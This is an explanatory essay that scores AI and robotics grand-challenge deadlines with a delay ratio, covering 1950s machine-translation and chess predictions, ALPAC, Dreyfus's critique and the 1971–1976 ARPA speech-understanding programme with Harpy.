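# The track record of deadlines set by AI and robotics grand challenges

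## What a dated goal is and how its outcome can be scored

A grand challenge is a hard public goal that a research community, government or company adopts to concentrate effort on it. The standard example is the American goal of putting a man on the moon within ten years. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics have set such goals since the 1950s, many of them with a target year, such as an intelligent computer by 1992 or robots that beat the football World Cup winners by 2050. A dated goal is an achievement and the date by which the people who set it say that they, or their field, will reach it. Many of those dates have passed, so the promises can be compared with what happened.

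Definitions of a grand challenge vary in strictness. The White House's *21st Century Grand Challenges* applies the term to ambitious but achievable goals that use science and technology to solve important problems and that might catch the public's imagination. Tom Kalil (2012), in *The Grand Challenges of the 21st Century*, a speech for the White House science office, acknowledged that no definition is universally accepted. The computer scientist Tony Hoare gave a stricter definition in *The Verifying Compiler* (January 2003), where a grand challenge is a commitment by a large part of a research community to a common goal that a team effort can achieve "within a predicted timescale". It may take a thousand person-years of work over ten years or more, and one can be set only when a field is mature enough to plan its own progress. *Criteria of maturity for a Grand Challenge*, from BCS, the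 British professional body for computing, has almost the same wording.

Under Hoare's definition, some estimate of time is part of the challenge. Kalil wanted "measurable targets for success and timing of completion" because an aim such as improving the human condition gives no guidance on what to do next. Raj Reddy, a Turing Award winner at Carnegie Mellon University, went further in his 2019 lecture *Grand Challenges of AI* and argued that a prize and a time limit speed up progress. His evidence was a list of prizes that had been won, including the Orteig Prize for a non-stop flight between New York and Paris, offered in 1919 and won in 1927. This is weak support because the list leaves out prizes that nobody won and has no comparison with similar problems that had no deadline.

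### Goals and forecasts

A dated goal states what people want to happen by a certain date, though newspapers often report it as a prediction. OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, part of an online statistics textbook, defines forecasting as predicting the future as accurately as possible from all the available information, and goals as what people would like to have happen. Planning means working out which actions would make the forecast match the goal. According to the textbook, organisations too often set goals without forecasting whether they are realistic.

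Suppose a laboratory sets a goal of building a robot that can clean any kitchen by 2030, and its director privately puts the chance of success at one in five. If the robot cannot do it by then, the laboratory has missed its goal, but the director's forecast was still sound. Forecasts with probabilities can be judged as a group, since about a fifth of the things a good forecaster rates at one in five should happen. A goal has no probability attached, and the people who set it may even have chosen an early date on purpose. Kalil quoted President Kennedy's view that a goal draws people towards it when it seems nearer and more manageable.

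The separation is not complete, though. Hoare and Kalil both require a grand challenge to be achievable. Kalil's example of a goal that fails this requirement is ending scarcity in five years, and it fails because of the date. Anyone who sets a dated goal therefore implies at least that the date is possible, but it is usually unclear how much more they imply. Hoare's list of past grand challenges includes both the moon landing, which succeeded, and a cure for cancer within ten years, which had failed by the 1970s.

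People who studied technological forecasting during the Cold War described this distinction as one between predictive and normative forecasting. Predictive, or exploratory, forecasting projects past trends forward to the most probable future, while normative forecasting starts from a desired future and works back to the steps that would produce it. François Hetman's *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a 1977 report for NATO's aerospace advisory group, described the two basic attitudes as foreseeing the future and bending it towards a desired image, and traced the exploratory and normative labels to a 1967 study by Erich Jantsch. Later writers split the field in three. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, follow a 2004 scheme in which "explorative" thinking prepares for several possible futures without picking the likeliest, so the word no longer means quite what it did for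 Jantsch.

A dated goal is normative in this sense, but the people who run a large research programme need both kinds of forecasting. Brian Gaines made this point in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, writing in the mid-1980s about Japan's national computer project and the Western responses to it. A government that wants a machine in ten years must also estimate what chips will cost by then. Gaines added that past forecasts about computing had been "notoriously wrong". Some promising technologies never matured and others developed much faster than expected, while overall trends generally arrived well before the predicted dates. This is a reason not to assume that every dated goal runs late, even though people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take (the planning fallacy).

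### The record for each goal

Scoring a dated goal takes six facts:

- who set it
- when they set it
- the deadline
- the test, meaning the condition that decides whether anyone has met the goal
- the result on the deadline
- the date on which someone met the goal, if that was not the deadline

The test is the part of a dated goal that causes the most trouble. Two Japanese government programmes that began in 1982 show why. According to Gaines, one aimed to build a computer that could perform ten billion arithmetic operations a second, a speed that anyone with the machine can measure. The other, the Fifth Generation project, had what Gaines called "less specific objectives", among them "knowledge processing systems" that would benefit all humankind.

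A goal's result at its deadline needs its own entry because verdicts go out of date. In 2003 Hoare listed a professional-standard program for the board game Go as "too difficult". Thirteen years later AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

With the dates in hand, the delay can be put as a single number, the delay ratio:

delay ratio = (year reached − year set) ÷ (deadline − year set)

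If a laboratory sets a goal in 2000 for 2010 and reaches it in 2015, the ratio of time taken to time promised is 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5. A ratio of 1 means the goal was reached on time, 2 means it took twice as long as promised, and anything below 1 means it was reached early. Dividing by the promised time puts short and long promises on the same scale, but it hides how many years late a goal was. A five-year delay gives a ratio of 2 on a five-year promise and only 1.1 on a fifty-year one.

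For a goal that nobody has reached yet, we can calculate only a lower limit on the delay ratio. If the laboratory in the example still had not succeeded in 2026, the ratio would be at least 26 ÷ 10 = 2.6, and the limit would rise by 0.1 each year after that. If the goal is impossible, the limit rises forever. Before the deadline, the limit is below 1. For example, a goal set in 2020 for 2040 and still open in 2026 has a lower limit of 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3, which rules out very early success but does not show whether success will come late.

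These lower limits complicate any average. Suppose three ten-year goals were set in 2000, and one was reached in 2010, one was reached in 2015 and one is still open in 2026. Leaving out the open goal gives an average ratio of 1.25. Counting it at its lower limit gives 1.7, which is still too low because the third goal will take longer than that, if anyone reaches it. The median, the middle value of the three, is 1.5 whatever happens to the open goal, so it is the safer summary as long as fewer than half the goals are open.

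### Narrow and broad readings of a test

Honest reviewers can disagree about whether a goal was met, even when it has a date and a test. For example, *Foundations and Grand Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (Reddy, 1988), a presidential address to the main American AI society, set out challenges to be met within thirty years. Ganesh Mani reviewed the list after the deadline in *Artificial Intelligence's Grand Challenges* (2021). Of the six explicit challenges, Mani marked one as complete, a chess machine that beats the world champion, and one as mostly done, a telephone that translates. The other four were unfinished: a car that avoids accidents, a mathematical discovery by machine, systems that learn for themselves from textbooks and observation, and factories that replicate themselves.

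Reddy and Mani disagree about the car goal, and their readings lead to very different scores. Reddy's 2019 lecture describes the challenge as "decided in 2005", when five driverless vehicles finished a desert race run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Mani went back to the target in the 1988 address, a cut of 80 to 90 per cent in the rate of road deaths. Between 1988 and 2018, American road deaths fell by 27 per cent per head of population and by 51 per cent per mile travelled.

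| | Chess machine | Car, narrow reading | Car, broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set, and deadline | 1988, for 2018 | 1988, for 2018 | 1988, for 2018 |
| Test | Beat the reigning world champion | Driverless vehicles complete a set course | Road death rate falls by 80–90% |
| Result in 2018 | Met | Met | Missed |
| Year reached | 1997 | 2005 | Not by the end of 2026 |
| Delay ratio | 0.3 | 0.6 | More than 1.2 |

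A weakness of the broad reading is that the target could in principle have been met without any intelligent cars. Mani points out that airbags, seat belts and less drunk driving also helped reduce deaths. This kind of test measures whether the world improved but, unlike a race, doesn't measure whether a machine worked.

Something similar happened with the textbook challenge, which in 1988 called for a machine that could read a first-year university physics textbook and answer questions on it. Reddy counted it as demonstrated in 2019, when the Allen Institute for AI's Aristo system answered more than 90 per cent of the questions on a New York science exam for eighth-graders, who are about thirteen. Mani notes that those questions were multiple-choice and had no diagrams. For the translating telephone, the standard became stricter instead. Mani was ready to call the goal complete because phone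 apps can interpret a live conversation, but Reddy's 2019 agenda still included speech translation among the top hundred languages, with under five per cent error, as an unfinished goal.

It is fairest to judge a goal by its original wording, and to score both readings if the wording allows two. A test that appears only after someone has passed it deserves much less weight. The choice of reading can make little difference, as in chess. IBM's Deep Blue won a single game against the champion Garry Kasparov in 1996 and a match in 1997. Reddy's lecture dates the success to 1996 and Mani's review dates it to 1997, so the delay ratio is either 0.27 or 0.3.

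Sharper tests would remove some of these disputes, but they are hard to write. In *A Summary of Previous Grand Challenge Proposals for Cognitive Systems*, written for DARPA, Bayer, Damianos and colleagues (2004) sorted dozens of proposals into fifteen categories and checked them against a list of criteria. A good test, by these criteria, has a simple measure of success, resists "cheap tricks", specifies what a system must do but not how, and sets a goal reachable in ten to twenty years. More often than not, the proposals lacked a clear measure. "Learn to Speak as Well as a Human" is hard to score, whereas "Lead an Orienteering Team to Victory" can be scored by whether the team wins. But the easier a test is to score, the more likely it is that a machine can pass it without the wider ability that made people care about the goal.

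### Demonstration and deployment

A demonstration is a system doing the task once or a few times under arranged conditions. Deployment, which can come years later, is routine use outside the laboratory or contest. Hetman reprinted a scale by the forecaster James Bright that divides a technology's progress into stages: scientific understanding, laboratory demonstration, full-scale prototype, first operational use, wide adoption, and social and economic consequences. Bright thought much of the confusion about technology came from people mixing up predictions about different stages.

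In the 1990s, Carnegie Mellon's Navlab 5 completed a coast-to-coast drive across the United States. Mani observes that the vehicle was specially rigged and did not lend itself to mass production. When Mani wrote, some twenty-five years later, no mass-produced vehicle had yet attempted sustained driving without any human controls. Rare events are part of the reason. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian after its software detected something in the road but failed to classify it. A company that sells cars to the public has to know how often such failures occur, and a single successful trip is little evidence of that.

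Some goals specify whether they mean a first demonstration or routine use. Hoare proposed a compiler (a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run) that would also prove the code correct. His test was deployment, since the project would count as a success only when the compiler was available as a standard tool in widely used software and people had tried it on millions of lines of code. A contest that asks a vehicle to finish a course tests only demonstration, so it would be unfair to mark its entrants down because nobody could buy the vehicle the next year. Many goals do not specify either stage. For those, separate dates for the first demonstration and for routine use give two delay ratios, and the gap between them is often more informative than either ratio.

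### How the cases were chosen

The eight cases compared here, some of them groups of related goals, range from the chess and translation promises of the 1950s to OpenAI's goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026. They were chosen because the original statement survives, it has a date, and other people recorded what happened afterwards. They are not a random sample of dated goals in AI and robotics. Famous successes and failures are the best documented, so the average delay across these cases is not an estimate for the whole field.

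## Early promises about chess, translation and general machine intelligence, 1954 to 1970

The earliest case is a forecast about translation. On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into an IBM 701 computer, which printed them in English. Linguists at Georgetown University had written the language rules. Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, reported in the New York Times that the system had a vocabulary of 250 words. Its developers believed that within a few years it might make translation "quick, accurate and easy". IBM planned to have a special translating machine ready in three to five years, and the Georgetown scholars expected to finish the language side in the same period. Léon Dostert, the Georgetown team's leader, told another newspaper that computers might well be translating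 in important fields of several languages in "five, perhaps three, years".

Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, explained how the system worked. Its dictionary held word stems and endings, each with one or two English equivalents and some code numbers. Six rules used the codes to choose an equivalent and set the word order. For example, the dictionary gave the Russian word *gyeneral* the code 21 and *mayor* the code 110. Whenever the program met a 110, it checked whether the previous word had a 21 and, if so, printed the two words in reverse order, so *gyeneral mayor* became "major general".

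For its 1954 demonstration, the Georgetown team had chosen a little over sixty sentences in advance, mostly about organic chemistry, with no questions or negatives. About twenty covered other subjects. These impressed the journalists most, but the team had written dictionary entries and codes specially for them, so a bigger dictionary would not have turned the program into a general translator. When Georgetown won a large grant in 1956, its researchers studied the 1954 method for a few months and abandoned it. Hutchins thinks Dostert's more important aim was probably to attract research money, and the demonstration did that.

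### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the American agencies that paid for translation research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review it. ALPAC (1966) defined machine translation as turning a text into a useful translation without human editing. By that definition there had been no machine translation of general scientific text, and "none is in immediate prospect". After eight years of work, Georgetown tried to produce useful output in 1962 but needed people to correct it. The corrected translations took slightly longer than ordinary human translation and cost more.

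The committee also cited a test in which readers of uncorrected machine translations of Russian physics papers were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Paul Garvin, the linguist behind the 1954 rules, told the committee that he would not advise his company to open a machine translation service.

In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) agreed that the translations were poor but found faults in the review. The committee considered only the American government's need for Russian documents, and it put past spending at $20 million when the true figure was probably closer to $12 or $13 million. It also printed sentences from the 1954 demonstration beside recent output and remarked that the old ones read better. The comparison was unfair because the 1954 system had to handle only sentences that its designers had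 picked. The demonstration damaged the field by raising expectations and later by making real systems look like a step backwards. Substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years, although a few projects continued into the 1970s.

Dostert's forecast has no precise test, so its delay ratio depends heavily on what counts as success. If rough translation counts, the ratio is (1963 − 1954) ÷ 5 = 1.8, because Georgetown had working systems at two research centres by 1963. If the translation must be usable without correction, the ratio is between 2.4 and 13.4, because the goal was still unmet in 1966 and Mani was ready to accept it as met, for telephone conversations, in 2021.

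### The four predictions of 1957

The best-known early predictions had a clearer deadline. Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, published a speech that Herbert Simon had given to the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957. Simon and Allen Newell had written some of the first AI programs, and they predicted that within ten years:

1. a computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it
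2. a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem
3. a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them

The forecasts also served as goals. A chess programmer quoted on the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page laughed at the chess prediction at the time, and recalled Simon's defence that such predictions galvanise a field. The speech offered little evidence, as Simon acknowledged. According to the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020), he warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". One program proved theorems in logic, another played fair checkers, and several knew the rudiments of chess.

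**Chess.** The chess program that Newell and Simon wrote with J. C. Shaw lost to a ten-year-old beginner in October 1960. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reported the loss in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a critique of the field, and added that no program could yet play even amateur chess. Dreyfus then lost to a program by Richard Greenblatt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968), the MIT researcher who arranged that game, rated the program's tournament play as creditable, which was still far below championship standard.

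IBM's Deep Blue won its match against Kasparov in May 1997, by 3.5 points to 2.5. The delay ratio is:

(1997 − 1957) ÷ (1967 − 1957) = 40 ÷ 10 = 4

Simon accepted this figure, according to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, a short encyclopedia entry. Reddy's 1988 goal, which the same match fulfilled, has a ratio of only 0.3. Reddy had the advantage of setting his goal when chess programs were about to beat their first grandmaster, whereas Simon and Newell made their prediction when programs could barely play.

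The method that worked also differed from the one behind the prediction. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a human player considers fewer than a hundred positions before a move, and hoped to program the rules of thumb that make this possible. Deep Blue searched 100 to 200 million positions a second, according to AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022). In *Deep Blue* (2002), Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built the machine, attributed its success to a special search chip and massively parallel computing, among other factors.

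Many early researchers expected a chess champion to reveal the general principles of intelligence. Luke Muehlhauser, who read many of the original sources, documented that hope in a review of early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker (Muehlhauser 2016). Deep Blue's win over Kasparov fulfilled Simon and Newell's prediction late, but it did not fulfill the larger hope. Most commentators, including Deep Blue's designer Feng-hsiung Hsu, did not regard the machine as truly intelligent, according to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*.

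By 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work on the foundations of mathematics. These were known results, and a program by Hao Wang soon proved all 52 in under five minutes without imitating human reasoning. Herbert Gelernter's program then proved theorems in school geometry. In 1960 Gelernter wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. He reasoned that three years earlier most people had doubted that the geometry program could exist. No machine had proved such a theorem by 1963. A writer in Fortune had suggested in 1958 only that a computer might "someday" prove a new theorem.

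Computers reached Simon and Newell's goal in stages. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more than a thousand cases. The theorem was important and new, but people had worked out the strategy. In 1996 a program by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years. The program found this proof itself, though few mathematicians outside the subject had heard of the problem. Later successes at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, do not count under Simon and Newell's wording because the organisers already know the answers.

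The importance of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is not in doubt. It was proved with the help of AI in November 2026, by which time AI had also solved other famous open problems. The delay ratio is 1.9 if a computer-assisted proof is enough, 3.9 if the machine must find the proof, and at most 6.9 if the theorem's importance must be beyond dispute. *Are Mathematicians in Jeopardy* (2011), a blog post, came close to the actual date with an imaginary news item, dated February 2026, in which an IBM program claimed to have solved the Riemann hypothesis. The real proof came nine months later. The post's date was based on the interval between two earlier IBM successes, which is a weak basis for a forecast.

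Simon's evidence for his music prediction was a computer at the University of Illinois that composed in the style of Palestrina. A judge whom Simon considered competent had found the result "aesthetically interesting". Because the prediction did not specify how many critics had to agree, a generous scorer could almost have marked it as met on the day of the speech. A better date is 1997, when an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for genuine Bach. But the audience was not a panel of critics, and imitating Bach is easier than writing original music of value, for which no agreed test exists.

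**Psychology.** Newell worked towards the fourth prediction for the rest of his life. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *The Research of Allen Newell*, traced the line from the Logic Theorist to Soar, a program that embodies a general theory of the mind. The prediction did fairly well in the study of thinking and problem solving, since many psychologists described the mind as a processor of information by the 1970s. It failed for psychology as a whole, because most theories of personality, emotion or social behaviour are neither programs nor descriptions of programs.

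| Prediction for 1967 | Narrow reading | Year and delay ratio | Broad reading | Year and delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess champion | Beats the champion in a match | 1997: 4.0 | Beats a champion by a clear margin | 2006: 4.9 |
| Important new theorem | Finds a proof that had eluded people for decades | 1996: 3.9 | Proves a theorem of undisputed importance | 2026 at the latest: at most 6.9 |
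| Valued music | Listeners mistake it for a great composer's work | 1997: 4.0 | Critics value it as original music | No agreed test |
| Psychological theories | Common in the study of thinking | 1970s: 1.3 to 2.2 | Most theories in all of psychology | Not by the end of 2026: more than 6.9 |

The chess entry for 2006 refers to the program Deep Fritz, which beat the champion Vladimir Kramnik by four points to two.

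### Machines as capable as people

Simon and other early researchers also made much larger promises, which later writers often quote without context. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubted that Simon was forecasting machines with general human-level intelligence, because the same passage went on to list jobs in which people would keep their greatest comparative advantage, such as operating earth-moving equipment and some face-to-face services.

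The context softens the promise less than it may seem. Comparative advantage depends on relative cost, so people can have one in a task that machines do better. Simon also distinguished what machines would be able to do from what it would be economical to have them do, and his twenty-year claim was about ability. Taken literally, the claim had failed by 1980 and was still unfulfilled in 2026, when robots could not do many kinds of manual work, so the delay ratio is more than 3.3.

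Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, wrote in 1967 that within a generation there would be few kinds of thinking that machines could not do, and that the problem of building an artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved." If a generation is thirty years, he missed his deadline in 1997. But his prediction covered only intellectual work, and by 2026 AI was proving major theorems and writing most of the leading AI companies' code. A generous scorer could count the prediction as met in 2026, with a ratio of actual to predicted time of about 2.

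In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he estimated that explosive growth in machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. These forecasts describe slightly different machines, but between 1959 and 1970 the expected date moved from about 1979 to about 1994.

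In a 1970 Life magazine article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine as intelligent as an ordinary person in three to eight years. This would be the most extreme promise of the period, but Minsky denied making it and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, recalled that Darrach had invented some quotations, taken others out of context and described demonstrations that never happened.

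Other errors in Darrach's Life article also cast doubt on its quotation from Minsky. Darrach misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. The quotation is therefore too unreliable to score or to use in a delay ratio. Minsky later said he had thought intelligent machines might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser was more cautious about this account, and the earliest source he could find for that position dates from 1981.

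### How typical the famous promises were

A survey from the early 1970s gives some idea of what less famous researchers thought. The AI researcher Donald Michie published it in 1973, and Muehlhauser reported the results. Michie's 67 respondents were British and American computer scientists working in or near the field of machine intelligence. When asked how long it would take to build computers with adult human intelligence, 27 per cent said twenty years or less, 32 per cent said twenty to fifty years, and 42 per cent said more than fifty. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

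Simon's estimate of twenty years would have put him among the most optimistic quarter or so of this group, and Minsky's estimate of a generation was closer to the middle. But Michie's respondents answered in 1972, after the failures in translation and chess, and a survey in 1960 might have found more optimism. They also gave no probabilities, so a respondent who thought twenty years was barely more likely than forty can't be distinguished from one who was certain of twenty. The 27 per cent had been proved wrong by 1992. In 2022, fifty years after the survey, no computer had the full range of an adult's abilities, so the largest group was right.

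Muehlhauser concluded that the excitement about AI between 1956 and 1973 was real, but that people often exaggerate it. Most early papers contained no forecast of when human-level machines would arrive, and sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to publish a date. Some well-known researchers were cautious in print. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military value until 1980. He expected people and computers to work closely together for perhaps fifteen years before that, but added that the period could be ten years or five hundred.

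### Dreyfus's objections

In 1965, while most of these promises were still open, Dreyfus compared forecasts with results in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He found that quick success on easy tasks was usually followed by diminishing returns. For example, a researcher promised in 1957 that a machine would read printed pages in about two years. In 1959 a critic of such promises suggested five years, and by 1963 a versatile reader was still not in sight. Dreyfus argued that an early success does not show how far away the goal is, since a man who climbs a tree could claim progress towards the moon.

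Dreyfus argued that people think in ways that the programs of the time left out. A chess player, for example, notices that a rook is undefended before calculating any moves, and does not seem to check every piece to find it. People also pick out the essential features of a problem and cope with ambiguous words. Dreyfus concluded that digital computers could handle rote tasks and simple formal systems such as logic or checkers, but would make little progress in chess and none in ordinary language or other everyday activity. He thought significant progress there would need a different kind of computer, more like the brain.

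Papert replied that the failure of one program does not show that a problem is unsolvable. He also argued that Dreyfus had ignored the size of computers. Even if tasks were beyond the machines of the 1950s, computers with a thousand or a million times the capacity might succeed. Deep Blue, a digital computer that won largely through enormous searches, later proved Papert right about chess. AI's command of ordinary language by 2026, also on digital computers, counts against Dreyfus too.

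Dreyfus still predicted the following decades better than the people he criticised. Muehlhauser judged his criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, but noted that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with those methods. Dreyfus's advantage would have been hard to see in 1965. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) compared him with the scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI became a named field. By every reasonable standard of the time, the scientists' optimistic predictions should have been far more reliable than an outside philosopher's, but they turned out much worse.

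## ARPA's five-year speech understanding programme, 1971 to 1976

In 1969 John Pierce, the Bell Laboratories engineer who had chaired the ALPAC review of machine translation, criticised speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal. He compared its attraction for funders to that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea. He thought recognisers would remain very limited until they understood speech about as well as a native speaker. ARPA (DARPA's name at the time) therefore needed a strong case before paying for speech research, and asked a study group under Allen Newell to find out what was feasible.

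According to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history that quotes the May 1971 report by Newell's group, the original goal was a system that could handle 10,000 words over the telephone by 1973. The group concluded that three years was "not enough time", but that five years gave "a reasonable chance of success" with an easier system. It cut the vocabulary to 1,000 words, replaced the telephone with a good microphone in a quiet room, and moved the date to 1976. Newell and Simon had allowed ten years in 1957 for machines that nobody knew how to build, but this time Newell's group reduced the goal until it seemed achievable by the deadline.

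### The specification

The 1971 specification called for a system that could follow connected speech, in which words run together without pauses. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, by Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, reprints a list that includes the conditions under which the system had to work, such as cooperative speakers and "a highly artificial syntax".

The main measure was semantic error, the share of sentences whose meaning the system got wrong, and the limit was 10 per cent. A system could misrecognise a small word and still pass if it sent the right request to the database. It also had to run in "a few times real time" on a computer that performed 100 million instructions a second. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, a talk from December 1977, Reddy translated this into about 300 million instructions for each second of speech.

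### The competing systems

ARPA paid several organisations to pursue the same goal, mainly Carnegie Mellon University, the engineering firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), the System Development Corporation (SDC), the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Most of them thought that a machine would need several kinds of knowledge, including pronunciation, grammar and the subject of the conversation, to make sense of unclear sounds. They disagreed about how to combine these kinds of knowledge.

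Carnegie Mellon tried several designs. Its Hearsay-I system, first demonstrated in 1972, followed the most promising interpretation first and got 69 per cent of sentences wrong across a range of tasks. Dragon, James Baker's 1974 system, put all the knowledge into one network and searched every path through it. Its error rate was 51 per cent, but it ran five to ten times more slowly than Hearsay-I.

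Hearsay-II, Carnegie Mellon's largest project, used independent programs that posted their guesses in a shared database called a blackboard. When one speaker asked, "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", the system first recognised "and Feldman" with confidence, worked backwards to "by Feigenbaum", and then joined this to the opening words.

Reddy, who led the Carnegie Mellon work, thought building a series of throwaway systems was perhaps the most important reason for its success. A designer faced ten to fifteen decisions with three to ten options each, which made at least a million possible designs. The effect of each choice depended on the others, so the team had to test complete systems.

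### How Harpy worked

Harpy, the system that met the goal, combined Dragon's single network with a faster search. Bruce Lowerre described it in a doctoral thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976). Most of the work took place before anyone spoke:

1. The builders wrote a grammar of allowed sentences. In a toy version, "please help" can be followed by "me" or "us", and "please show" by "me" or "us" and then "everything" or "something". This grammar allows six sentences.
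2. A program turned the grammar into a network of words. Each route from start to finish was a possible sentence.
3. The program replaced every word with a smaller network of the sounds in its possible pronunciations. It also applied rules for the places where neighbouring words run together.

For the 1,011-word task, the finished network had 15,000 points, or nodes, and took 13 hours of computer time to build. Recognition then went as follows:

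4. Harpy divided the recording into short segments of sound and compared them with templates, which the team had adjusted to the speaker's voice.
5. Starting at the beginning of the network, it scored how well each possible next node matched the next segment, and added this to the score of the path so far.
6. After each segment, it dropped every path whose score was too far below the best one. If the best path had 90 points and the permitted gap was 20, any path below 70 would go.
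7. At the end of the recording, the best surviving path gave the sentence.

Harpy used a method called beam search. When several interpretations sounded alike, it kept many paths and slowed down, and when one was clearly ahead it kept only a few. It typically had to check about 3 per cent of the nodes in its network. Keeping several paths let Harpy use later sounds to correct for a badly pronounced word, which could cause a system that commits itself early to discard the right sentence.

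### The 1976 evaluation

Newell's group had wanted researchers to test their claims on high-quality public data, so that outsiders could compare systems. In 1976 only Carnegie Mellon's two systems used the same task and test sentences. SRI's system is missing from the comparison because it ran only with a simulated version of the part that processed sound. Erman and colleagues reprinted the results for the other four:

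| System | Task | Test sentences | Speakers | Average choice of next word | Semantic error | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Carnegie Mellon) | Document retrieval | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II (Carnegie Mellon) | Document retrieval | 22 | 1 | 33 or 46 | 9% or 26% | 85 |
| HWIM (BBN) | Travel planning | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC's system | Data retrieval | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

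The two figures for Hearsay-II are for a simpler and a more complex grammar. Its 9 per cent appears to pass the test, but that is two errors in 22 sentences, and a third would have raised the rate to 14 per cent. Reddy reported 16 per cent on about a hundred sentences. Harpy's result is much firmer because it made about nine errors in 184 sentences, or 5 per cent, and would have needed nineteen to fail. Erman and colleagues, who had built Hearsay-II, acknowledged that only Harpy clearly met the specification.

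Harpy had been ready since 13 August 1976, about six weeks before the September demonstration. Its results compare with the specification as follows:

| Specification, 1971 | Harpy, 1976 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Connected speech | Connected sentences | Met |
| Many cooperative speakers of General American | Three men and two women | Met, if five is "many" |
| Quiet room, good microphone | Computer terminal room, close-talking microphone | Met |
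| Slight tuning for each speaker | 20 to 30 training sentences each | Depends on "slight" |
| 1,000 words, slightly selected | 1,011 words, not selected for ease | Exceeded |
| Highly artificial syntax, constrained task | Fixed grammar for requests about documents | Met |
| Graceful interaction | No measurement | Cannot be scored |
| Under 10% semantic error | 5%, with 91% of sentences correct word for word | Exceeded |
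| About 300 million instructions per second of speech | 28 million | Exceeded |
| Demonstration in 1976 | September 1976 | On time |

The programme took the five years planned, so its delay ratio is 5 ÷ 5 = 1. Harpy needed about 80 seconds to process one second of speech on Carnegie Mellon's computer, but would have needed about 0.3 seconds on the faster machine in the specification. Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI of a five-year prediction "realized on time and within budget".

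### The dispute over the grammar

Harpy could follow less ordinary English than its 1,000-word vocabulary suggests, because its grammar ruled out most of those words at each point in a sentence. On average about 33 words could come next, and Erman and colleagues give a figure of only 10 under a different way of counting. Harpy also could not recognise a sentence missing from its network, even one made up entirely of familiar words.

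An experiment with Hearsay-II shows how much the grammar mattered. Erman and colleagues ran 34 sentences under different vocabularies and grammars. The system misunderstood 12 per cent of them with 1,011 words and the tightest grammar, but 21 per cent with only 250 words and a looser grammar.

In 1983, researchers at IBM, who worked on speech without ARPA money, wrote that vocabulary size by itself was "practically useless as a measure of difficulty". They proposed perplexity instead, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that a system must choose between at each step. IBM also ran its own recogniser on Harpy's task, so it treated the task as a useful benchmark despite objecting to the usual description of its difficulty.

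Harpy's defenders can point out that the specification had openly asked for an artificial syntax five years earlier. Researchers in the programme saw such restrictions as part of the idea. *A Framework For Speech Understanding* (Paxton, 1977), a thesis from the SRI project, defined a speech-understanding system as one that relies heavily on grammar, meaning and context. But a February 1973 SRI report described a broader aim, saying that the system should be able to hold "a natural conversation about a specific problem domain", which Harpy could not do.

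The programme met its goal as originally worded, and the more ambitious description came from a contractor's report rather than from the test. The narrow conditions still limit what the result proved. Harpy's word error rate on spoken digits was 2 per cent. It rose to 7 per cent across twenty speakers when Harpy used general templates instead of ones tuned to each person, and to 11 per cent over the telephone.

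### Why the goal could be scored

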